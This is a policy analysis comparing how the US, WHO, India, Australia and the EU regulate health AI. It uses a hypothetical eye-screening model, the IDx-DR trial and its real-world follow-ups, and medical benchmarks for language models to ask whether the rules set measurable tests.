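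| Fairness | Process: describe data on protected groups | Process: publish audit results by group | Process: look for bias across populations and care settings | Process: identify effects on vulnerable groups | Process: examine data for harmful bias |
| Transparency | Process: publish a yearly inventory | Process: disclose training data | Principle only | Process: keep an internal register | Process: give buyers instructions |
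| Human oversight | Process: train operators and let them intervene | Principle only | Process: match supervision to risk | Process: plan when to shut the system down | Process: build in controls and assign competent staff |
| Accountability | Process: an official signs for the risk | Process: independent audits | Principle only | Process: name a responsible person | Process: keep a technical file |
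| Privacy | Process: assess effects on privacy | Process: data protection assessment | Absent from the seven sutras | Process: flag uses of sensitive data | Process: safeguards for sensitive data |
| Monitoring after deployment | Process: review periodically | Process: audit after release | Process: watch for drift | Process: track performance | Process: monitor and report dangers |
| Redress | Process: human review and appeal | Principle only | Principle only | Process: a way to contest decisions | Process: explanations on request, for listed uses |
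| Sustainability | Absent | Principle only | Principle only | Principle only | Principle only: left to voluntary codes |

Of the 45 cells, 34 are processes, nine are principles and two are gaps. The tests with specific figures, such as WHO's evaluation of tuberculosis software and the EU's rules for HIV tests, are in separate documents that cover particular kinds of medical product. A hospital that wants a figure can therefore start with the rules for the type of product it uses.

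The marks measure how specific a text is, not its legal force. *From principles to binding rules* (2026), a study of Saudi Arabia's health AI policy, scored jurisdictions from 0 to 2 on ten subjects, with 2 for enacted law or comparable regulatory guidance and at most 1 for voluntary principles and drafts. On that scale, a law that requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy scores higher than a voluntary test with a pass mark. That ranking might suit a patient who wants to sue, but a hospital choosing between two products would find the test more useful.

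### The common sources

Much of the overlap comes from four international or widely used documents. The oldest is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries. The others are NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators try to align their rules.

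| Source | What it asks for | Links to the five |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Five values: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency; robustness and safety; accountability | The US and Australia are members; the AI Act defines AI in nearly the same words; India is linked through the G20 |
| NIST framework | Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and four functions: govern, map, measure and manage | Australia aligned its practices with it; M-25-21 has similar steps |
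| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system, with policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits | Australia aligned its practices with it; the EU is drafting its own quality management standard |
| IMDRF principles | Ten practices for data, testing, use by people and monitoring | The US, EU and Australian regulators are members, India's is an affiliate and WHO is an observer |

OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, that endorse the OECD's AI principles. India is not an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20, whose leaders in 2019 welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. WHO's six principles came from its own expert consultation, so their resemblance to the OECD's five is weaker evidence of borrowing.

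The OECD principles are also vague in the same way as the later texts. They tie a duty to the context and the "state of the art" four times, and the AI Act uses similar wording. The OECD could hardly set a sensitivity figure in a text meant for dozens of governments and every industry, but the governments that adopted its values mostly left out such figures too.

In the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST deliberately leaves the choice of metrics and "the precise threshold values for those metrics" to organizations' human judgement. It says accuracy figures should always come with a clearly defined, realistic test set and details of the method, but breaking the results down by group is optional.

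ISO/IEC 42001 covers only how a company organizes its work, so a hospital shouldn't treat a certificate as evidence of a model's sensitivity. A well-run company is more likely to notice a bad model, though.

The IMDRF principles are the most useful of the four for medicine. The ten are "practically identical" to a set that the US, UK and Canada published in 2021, according to Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*. IMDRF asks developers to

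- test on patients who represent the intended population, in a large enough sample,
- keep training and test data independent,
- justify the reference standard that decides which answers are right,
- derive "clinically meaningful performance goals" from the product's benefits and risks, and
- tell users how the model performs in appropriate subgroups.

Training and test sets may not be independent even if they share no photographs. If a company trains the eye model on photographs of patients' left eyes and tests it on the same patients' right eyes, the model may do well by picking up features of those particular patients. IMDRF therefore tells developers to consider links between the two sets through patients, clinics and equipment.

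These principles cover most of what a measurable test needs, but the developer still sets the performance goal and the principles do not name an outside checker. In April 2026 IMDRF circulated a draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), with an appendix of common evaluation metrics. A shared list could make results easier to compare across countries, even if each regulator still had to decide what counts as good enough. Generative AI will be harder to evaluate, and IMDRF concedes that the science of measuring its performance is still maturing.

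IMDRF's influence is easiest to see in device law. India's grid for classifying medical software matches, cell for cell, one that the forum published in 2014, with letters in place of numbers. The FDA presents the ten principles on its page *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. Device regulators' requirements may therefore be more alike across countries than those in the general AI texts.

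### What counting principles can show

The best-known comparison of AI guidelines is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019). It coded the contents of 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies and grouped the codes under 11 principles.

| Principle | Documents that included it, of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
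| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

The table leaves out four principles with middling or low counts, such as trust and dignity. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half. The sample leaned heavily toward rich countries. The US and UK produced 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

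Part of this agreement comes from the counting method. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under "justice and fairness" if it dealt with bias, equal access, diversity or the right to challenge a decision. A document that promised only an appeals process and one that promised only balanced data would both have counted, although they have no duty in common. The researchers acknowledged that the documents differed in what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out.

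Larger samples have given similar results. *The fragmentation of responsible AI* (2026) describes Corrêa and colleagues' study of 200 guidelines. The study found 17 principles, and transparency was again the most common. In health, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), a European position paper, reports "striking overlap" among guidelines on six themes, including human oversight.

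The five texts agree on nearly all the principles, but this is poor evidence that they impose the same duties. Of the 45 cells in the comparison table, 43 contain at least a principle. Of the 34 processes in the texts, only the EU's eight will be law for private companies, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. The eight American processes bind federal agencies, and the 18 from WHO, India and Australia are advice.

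Two recent reviews suggest that the advice is also hard to apply. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) searched 10,175 records and found 19 governance frameworks for health AI. Of these, 17 included ethical principles and 18 covered validation or evaluation. Two reviewers scored each framework from 1 to 7 on five aspects of quality. On "implementability", which includes costs, barriers and feasibility, 17 of the 19 scored 3 or less. WHO's 2024 guidance had the best overall score of any international framework, 77%, but scored 2 for implementability. WHO's 2021 guidance scored 3.

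These scores measure how well a document explains how to carry out its advice, so a low score does not prove that nobody followed it. Alami and colleagues also had to adapt a tool meant for other kinds of health guidance. Still, most of these frameworks give little help to a ministry that wants to know how many staff an audit program needs.

*Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) compared 673 research publications on hospital AI with WHO's six principles. Of these, 49% discussed equity in depth, but only 26% did so for well-being and safety and 6% for sustainability. The publications covered an average of two principles in depth, both before and after WHO released its guidance in 2021.

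That average is weak evidence that WHO had no influence. The review included only publications that mentioned at least one of the principles, so it would have missed the effect if WHO had led more researchers to mention ethics at all. The results for the 44 studies that developed a clinical tool are more worrying. Twenty-one discussed transparency in depth, five discussed well-being and safety, and three discussed responsibility. None of the tools had reached routine care. Ihaddouchen and colleagues concluded that developers acknowledged the principles but rarely put them into practice.

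### One word, several duties

"Fairness" can mean obeying discrimination law, giving people equal access to care, or using representative data. M-25-21 is closer to the legal meaning because it requires agencies to describe what their data contain about protected groups. WHO's goal of the widest suitable use of AI and India's goal of reducing health inequities are both largely about access. The EU's Article 10 concerns data.

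These meanings can lead to very different spending. Suppose a region has 1,000 rural and 1,000 urban people with diabetic eye disease, and the company trained its model on photographs that match the region's population. Clinics with cameras reach 300 of the rural patients and 800 of the urban ones. The model's sensitivity is 78% for rural patients and 93% for urban ones, so it detects 234 rural cases and 744 urban cases.

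An official who thinks fairness means good data might pay for more rural photographs. If that raised rural sensitivity to 93%, the program would find 279 rural cases. One who thinks it means access would buy cameras for rural clinics, and if those clinics reached 800 patients, the unimproved model would find 624 cases. A lawyer checking for discrimination against protected groups might see nothing to fix. NIST similarly warns that a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities or poor access to technology.

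Human oversight also means different things in different documents. Under the AI Act, the developer must design controls that let people stop or override the system, and the deployer must assign competent staff to use them. M-25-21 adds a right of review for the people affected. The ethical guidelines of India's medical research council call for a "Human in The Loop" with ultimate control over clinical decisions, according to *AI ethics in Indian healthcare* (2026).

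A benefits office could provide one kind of oversight and fail at the others. Even if its software has an excellent override button, a caseworker who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has only 72 seconds for each. An appeals process helps only the people who use it, so if the software wrongly rejects 300 applicants for home care and a fifth of them appeal successfully, the other 240 still don't receive care.

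IMDRF's better approach is to assess how well the people and the AI perform together. The office could plant known errors among the day's decisions and count how many the caseworkers catch. A rule could then set a minimum number to catch, which is impossible if "oversight" only means that a person is present.

The transparency requirements differ mainly in who can see the information. American agencies publish their inventories, whereas Australian organizations can keep their registers private. The EU's technical file goes to regulators and examiners, and WHO wants governments to be able to inspect source code. An organization could meet any of these requirements without telling patients how often the system is wrong.

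### Disagreements that go beyond wording

India's "innovation over restraint" sutra has parallels elsewhere. The OECD also wants governments to encourage innovation, and the White House put "accelerating" AI in the title of M-25-21. India's committee went further by ranking innovation above caution when other things are equal. Jobin and colleagues had found that guidelines rarely made clear which principle should take priority when two conflict, but the sutra does so for innovation and caution.

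The ranking matters most when evidence is missing. If nobody has tested a tool for assigning hospital beds, an Indian official could cite the sutra as a reason to try it now, while WHO's European office would judge progress by whether the hospital was ready to supervise the tool. The difference is much smaller for medical devices, because an Indian company needs a licence regardless of the sutra.

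Equity is a sharper point of disagreement because American policy has changed. The current HHS strategy leaves equity out, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. NIST says it is revising the framework. Australia aligned its practices with the 2023 version, which lists fairness, defined to include equity, among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The NIST framework is one of the common sources behind the requirements, and it may soon support less agreement among them.

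The United States is also a member of the OECD, whose principles call for reducing "economic, social, gender and other inequalities". The OECD's 2024 revision put more weight on addressing misinformation, one of the subjects that NIST now has to remove. The conflict has no direct legal consequence because OECD recommendations are only political commitments.

Other countries are moving in the opposite direction from the US. *Emerging Trends in National Artificial Intelligence Governance for Health* (Leal, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) names equity and digital inclusion among the themes reshaping national strategies. For American patients, the loss of the earlier rule that agencies test for differences between demographic groups matters more than the removal of the word "equity".

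The last disagreement is over whether to legislate at all. *AI ethics in Indian healthcare* places the OECD's broad principles at one end of a spectrum and the AI Act at the other, and concludes that India lacks the EU's detailed, binding rules and advance enforcement for high-risk AI. That conclusion fits SAHI but is too harsh on India's device law, which is binding.

Comparing only the main texts exaggerates this divide, because M-25-21 governs agencies that use AI, while most of the AI Act's high-risk duties fall on companies that supply it. *Artificial intelligence-enabled healthcare access and user experience* (2026) similarly notes that device approval, health-information rules and online-care rules apply to different products, organizations and users.

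Leal and colleagues distinguish jurisdictions that add a general AI law to their health rules, such as the EU, from those that rely on existing regulators, such as the US and the UK. South Korea also has a general AI law, but its digital medical products law takes precedence wherever it specifically covers a requirement. A similar rule could spare European device companies some duplication, but it would protect patients equally well only if the health law's version of each duty were at least as strict as the AI law's. The EU has attached that condition to the Commission's new power to limit overlapping duties.

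All four governments already have binding law on medical devices. For these devices, the choice between a general AI act and sector rules mostly affects how much a company must document about its data and bias. The choice matters more for software outside device law, such as scheduling tools, as in Australia's debate over mandatory guardrails. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* finds that US patients' means of redress are spread across federal and state law. A patient harmed by a scheduling tool would first have to work out which law applied.

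## One screening model tested against all five

The hypothetical eye-screening model detects 93% of urban cases of diabetic eye disease but only 78% of rural ones. No rule in the five regimes makes that 15-point gap an automatic failure. But in the United States, India, Australia and the EU, a device regulator or examiner could see the rural figure and keep the model off the market.

### Five verdicts

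In the United States, a federal clinic that wanted the model would have to test it under M-25-21, but the clinic's agency would choose the measure and the pass mark, and a reviewer from the same agency would check the paperwork. The company also needs FDA authorization to sell to anyone, and FDA has a rule for software that screens photographs of the retina. Under that rule, published in eCFR, the online federal code, the company must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values (how often a positive or a negative result is right), with a confidence interval for each. It must also test the software under the conditions in which clinics will use it, and measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. The rule sets no pass mark, so an FDA reviewer judges whether the results are good enough.

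The rule also doesn't require separate results for each patient group. FDA could add this requirement, because its rule for one type of radiology software, also in eCFR, requires enough test cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance in each. Similar wording for eye screening would expose the company's gap if FDA counted rural patients as an important cohort.

WHO requires nothing from the company. A health ministry that followed WHO's guidance would ask for an outside audit and proof of performance from real clinics, then decide for itself whether 78% was acceptable.

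In India, the evaluation required for the company's licence must cover different care settings, so it should reveal the rural figure. The drug regulator would then judge whether the company's own pass mark was high enough.

In Australia, each hospital sets its own pass mark once the device regulator has accepted the company's evidence. A hospital that requires 80% sensitivity in rural clinics has grounds to reject the model, while one that requires 75% can buy it.

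In the EU, from August 2028, the company will submit a technical file to a notified body, and the verdict will depend on the thresholds the company set before testing. The model passes if the company sets a single threshold of 85% for all patients, but fails if it also applies that threshold to rural patients separately. The notified body can object to the use of a single overall threshold, but the AI Act doesn't require it to.

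The table below scores the rules on the four parts of a measurable test. "Yes" means the rule specifies that part, "partly" means it narrows the choice or requires someone to choose in advance, and "no" means it leaves the choice open. For the outside check, "yes" means someone outside the company and the hospital reviews the evidence, even if the company ran the test.

| Rule | Measure | Data | Pass mark | Outside check |
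|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: M-25-21 | No | Partly | No | No |
| US: FDA rule for retinal software | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| WHO: general guidance | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| India: SAHI | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| India: device rules | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Australia: *Guidance for AI Adoption* | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Australia: device law | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| EU: AI Act with device law | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

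Every rule calls for data that resemble real use, but none specifies how many patients the company needs or which groups it must compare. Only two specify which measure to use, largely because most of these texts cover many kinds of product. All four clear outside checks come from medical device law, which provided for reviewers long before anyone wrote AI principles.

None of the five gets a "yes" in the pass-mark column. The developer, the hospital or a product reviewer sets the pass mark, or the decision waits for a technical standard. A reviewer can still require a specific figure for an individual product, as the FDA did for a real eye-screening device.

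### IDx-DR and its preset goals

In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the photographs. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorized in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision.

Ten primary care offices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease. Office staff who had never photographed an eye took a four-hour course and then operated the system. Certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same patients' eyes with a different camera. Three readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded those photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's output. IDx, the system's maker, paid for the trial, but an outside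 contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it and to the results until the data were final.

The task was to detect "more than mild" disease, the level at which a patient should see a specialist. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had disease at that level.

| | Level the trial had to rule out | Goal | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
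| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The software found 173 of the 198 cases. The table's results come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw counts. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces FDA's decision summary, attributes the goals to expected enrollment and "prespecified regulatory requirements".

The trial's formal pass mark was lower than the 85% goal people usually quote. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The sensitivity estimate exceeded 85%, but its interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not show that the true sensitivity is above 85%.

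By the same standard, the invented model would pass overall, with a sensitivity of 90% (interval 88% to 92%) and a specificity of 85%. It would fail for rural patients, because its sensitivity of 78% is below the goal and the interval, 72% to 84%, includes 75%. If the company tested 1,000 rural patients with the disease and again found 78%, the interval would shrink to about 75.4% to 80.6%. The model would then pass the formal test but still miss the goal, so a rule has to specify whether a model must meet the goal or only pass the test.

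The FDA set no separate goals for subgroups in the IDx-DR trial. Abràmoff and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in sensitivity by age, sex, race, ethnicity or clinic, but with 198 cases this is only modest reassurance. If Black participants had the disease as often as everyone else, about 56 of the cases were among Black participants, and a sensitivity gap of less than ten percentage points would probably have gone undetected.

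The software could not read the photographs of 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease. If a clinic sent these patients home, sensitivity would drop to 83% (173 of 208), but the product's instructions are to retest or refer them.

The FDA based its rule for retinal software on this decision but left out the two goals. A later company may therefore have to show that its product is about as good as one already on sale, but the rule doesn't require the product to reach 85%.

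### What later studies found

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Only 63% got a result, compared with 96% in the American trial. Staff could not get a full set of images for 92 patients, and the software rejected the images from another 228.

Much of the difference comes from how the hospital used the system. The American offices could retake photographs and use drops to widen the pupils, which 24% of their patients needed. The German study allowed neither drops nor retakes after a rejection, to imitate a busy clinic. It also photographed some patients with a second camera that the US authorization does not cover. The German figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the system can do, though it indicates what can happen when a clinic skips drops and retakes.

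The missing results greatly reduce the benefit. If the hospital referred the 320 patients without a result, along with the 152 whom the software graded as moderate or severe, it would send 54% of its patients to a specialist. Older people would also benefit least, because patients with rejected photographs were 61 years old on average, compared with 46 for those with a result.

The software overestimated the severity of the disease in 41% of the German patients who got a result and underestimated it in 5%. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* reports more favorable results for 1,350 patients screened between 2021 and 2023. The software rejected the photographs of 209 patients. It cleared 795 of the rest, and two retina specialists agreed with all 795 decisions.

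The answer also depends on how the disease is graded. A Dutch study described in the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* compared IDx-DR with three specialists. Its sensitivity for disease that needs referral was 91% under one standard set of grading criteria and 68% under another. Specialists can also disagree with each other. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three Polish specialists graded photographs from 335 screening visits. They agreed on the severity for only two of the 36 patients with more than mild disease.

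A system that rejects many photographs may be safer than one that accepts all of them. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested a different product, RetinaLyze, in ten Danish practices. Human checkers found 68 photographs unreadable, but the software flagged none of them. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that specialists at a community health center in Moga, India, could not grade 50 of 686 eyes, and that the software recognized only 8% of those 50 as unreadable. A company could therefore advertise that its software reads 99% of photographs even when some of those readings are unreliable.

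### Should a general text contain a number?

A pass mark that suited IDx-DR would be wrong for many other products, and even for eye screening in some places. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists using the usual examination found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading standard. A general law requiring 90% sensitivity would have kept IDx-DR off the market, even though it missed far fewer cases than those specialists.

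The right balance between missed cases and false alarms also varies. *From validation to public health impact* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes an economic study in which the most accurate model was not always the most cost-effective. The best choice depended on how common the disease was, what each kind of error cost, and how many patients the health service could treat. *Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model* reports that another product, EyeArt, had a sensitivity of about 95% in both England and the United States, but a specificity of 54% in England and 85% in the US study. The two studies defined the disease differently. EyeArt would have met IDx-DR's specificity goal of 82.5% in the US study but not in England.

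Open wording also lets a developer choose an easy test. Studies of eye-screening software show how much that choice can matter.

| Choice | Higher sensitivity | Lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the photographs (IDx-DR and a nearly identical version) | 97%, laboratory collection | 87%, primary care offices |
| Grading criteria (IDx-DR, Netherlands) | 91%, European criteria | 68%, international criteria |
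| Unreadable photographs (RetinaLyze, Denmark) | 80%, left out | 74%, included |

The Danish figures rest on only 19 photographs with disease, so that difference could be chance. The other two differences are large enough to turn a failure into a pass, even if everyone reports honestly. Leaving out unreadable photographs is also common. Chen and Chen cite a review of 34 real-world studies that found a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%, but those figures cover only photographs the software could grade.

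There is a convincing case for leaving the pass mark out of general texts, but not for leaving out the other test requirements. A general text can require developers to count every patient who sits down at the camera, to name the groups they will compare and the largest acceptable gap between them, and to write all this down before the test. It can also require someone outside the company to hold the test data. A rule can specify what to measure without setting figures, as FDA's rule for retinal software does for four measures. A regulator or standards body that knows the disease can then set the pass mark.

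A separate pass mark for rural patients need not require a very large study. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that they needed 149 people with the disease to have a good chance of ruling out a sensitivity of 75% if the true sensitivity was 85%. If one in ten rural people with diabetes has the disease, the invented company would have to screen about 1,500 of them, far fewer than the 7,300 it would need to estimate rural sensitivity to within three percentage points.

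### Reporting standards and model cards

TRIPOD+AI, a reporting standard that Collins and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what researchers should disclose about studies of models that predict a diagnosis or a future illness. It covers the model's performance, with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. If the invented company followed it and treated rural patients as a key subgroup, readers would see the 78% but would still have to decide whether it was good enough.

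Krogh and colleagues followed a similar standard, STARD, which covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. They report that they tested 183 patients without a formal sample size calculation, and that the interval for sensitivity runs from 51% to 88%. The study is not strong, but its good reporting lets a buyer see that the result is too uncertain to rely on.

Model cards, which federal rules will soon stop requiring, give buyers much the same information in a shorter form. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) offers a template. It also worked with the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, to write guidance for them.

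*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission and CHAI, advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, how they looked for bias, and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents the hospital's own patients. It also advises hospitals to check whether a tool has been tested on the populations they serve, and to keep checking the tool after deployment, more often if it influences clinical decisions. A rural hospital that did all this would probably discover the gap. The guidance sets no pass marks and is explicitly not meant to validate the tools themselves.

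In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that it covers how an organization governs and monitors AI, and does not certify individual products. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certification. Patients there can reasonably expect someone to be monitoring the AI, but the certification is not evidence that any particular model is accurate.

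### The laboratories that never opened

CHAI originally planned something much closer to a measurable test. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of independent "assurance labs" that would test AI products before hospitals bought them. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 labs spread across the country's regions and populations, and told reporters that two would be running by the end of 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes how the plan collapsed in early 2025.

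Members had not settled who would pay for the tests, how labs would disclose conflicts of interest, or how poorer hospitals would get the results. Critics feared that large technology companies in the coalition would control which start-ups could enter the market. Placing the labs at academic medical centers also raised questions about intellectual property. Anderson now calls the idea a mistake and says hospitals wanted more help monitoring AI after they had bought it. One well-funded hospital told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

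The Trump administration then ruled out federal support. In October 2025, two senior health officials accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and wrote that HHS would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs. They had a point about accountability, since a private group partly funded by vendors should not decide on its own which products hospitals can buy. But a lab can publish test results without the power to block a sale.

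The economic case for shared testing is strong. One lab could measure the eye model's rural sensitivity to within three points by screening 7,300 people. If 50 hospitals each did this separately, they would have to screen 365,000 people in total. Each hospital would still need a smaller check of its own, because cameras, staff and patients differ. WHO's tuberculosis evaluation already works roughly this way, and India's BODH platform could do the same.

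A small version of the idea remains in the United States. The company BeeKeeper AI tests heart failure models from different vendors on patient data from two medical schools, inside a secure system. This provides suitable data and an outside tester, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough.

### When the product is a general-purpose language model

The makers of IDx-DR locked the software before the trial, and it could give only three answers: disease detected, not detected, or photograph not good enough. A general-purpose language model has no fixed set of answers, and its developer may replace it within months, so a similar trial would soon be out of date.

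Developers and researchers use benchmarks instead. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to write criteria for grading the response to each conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Another AI model grades the responses, and it agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score at release, 60%, but newer models have since scored higher.

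HealthBench specifies the measure and the data, which most of the government texts don't. It has no pass mark, and an average score can hide a dangerous omission. Suppose a user with diabetes writes that dark spots have suddenly appeared in one eye. The criteria might give 10 points for advising an urgent examination and 20 for explaining the causes, asking sensible questions and writing clearly. An answer that does everything except mention the urgency gets 20 of 30 points. An answer that gives the urgent advice and earns half of the other points gets the same score, though it is much safer. A hospital would do better to set a separate limit on how often a model may miss an emergency.

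Checking is also weak when a company scores its own model on its own benchmark. OpenAI published the conversations and criteria, so outsiders can repeat the test, but developers can also train on them. BODH keeps its test data hidden to prevent such training.

Stanford's MedHELM, also from 2025, covers a wider range of medical work, divided into 121 tasks with the help of clinicians. Models generally did better at writing clinical notes than at supporting clinical decisions, so a hospital should look up the score for its own task and ignore the overall ranking.

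Even when a model scores well on the right task, the people who use it may not. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what was wrong and where to seek care. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 35%, and did no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. The people using the models often left out important details or did not act on good suggestions.

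Those models are now old, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details, but only testing them with real users can show whether they are. A health service testing a chatbot that advises people with diabetes about their eyes could count how many users with warning signs book an examination, and set the minimum acceptable number before the trial starts.
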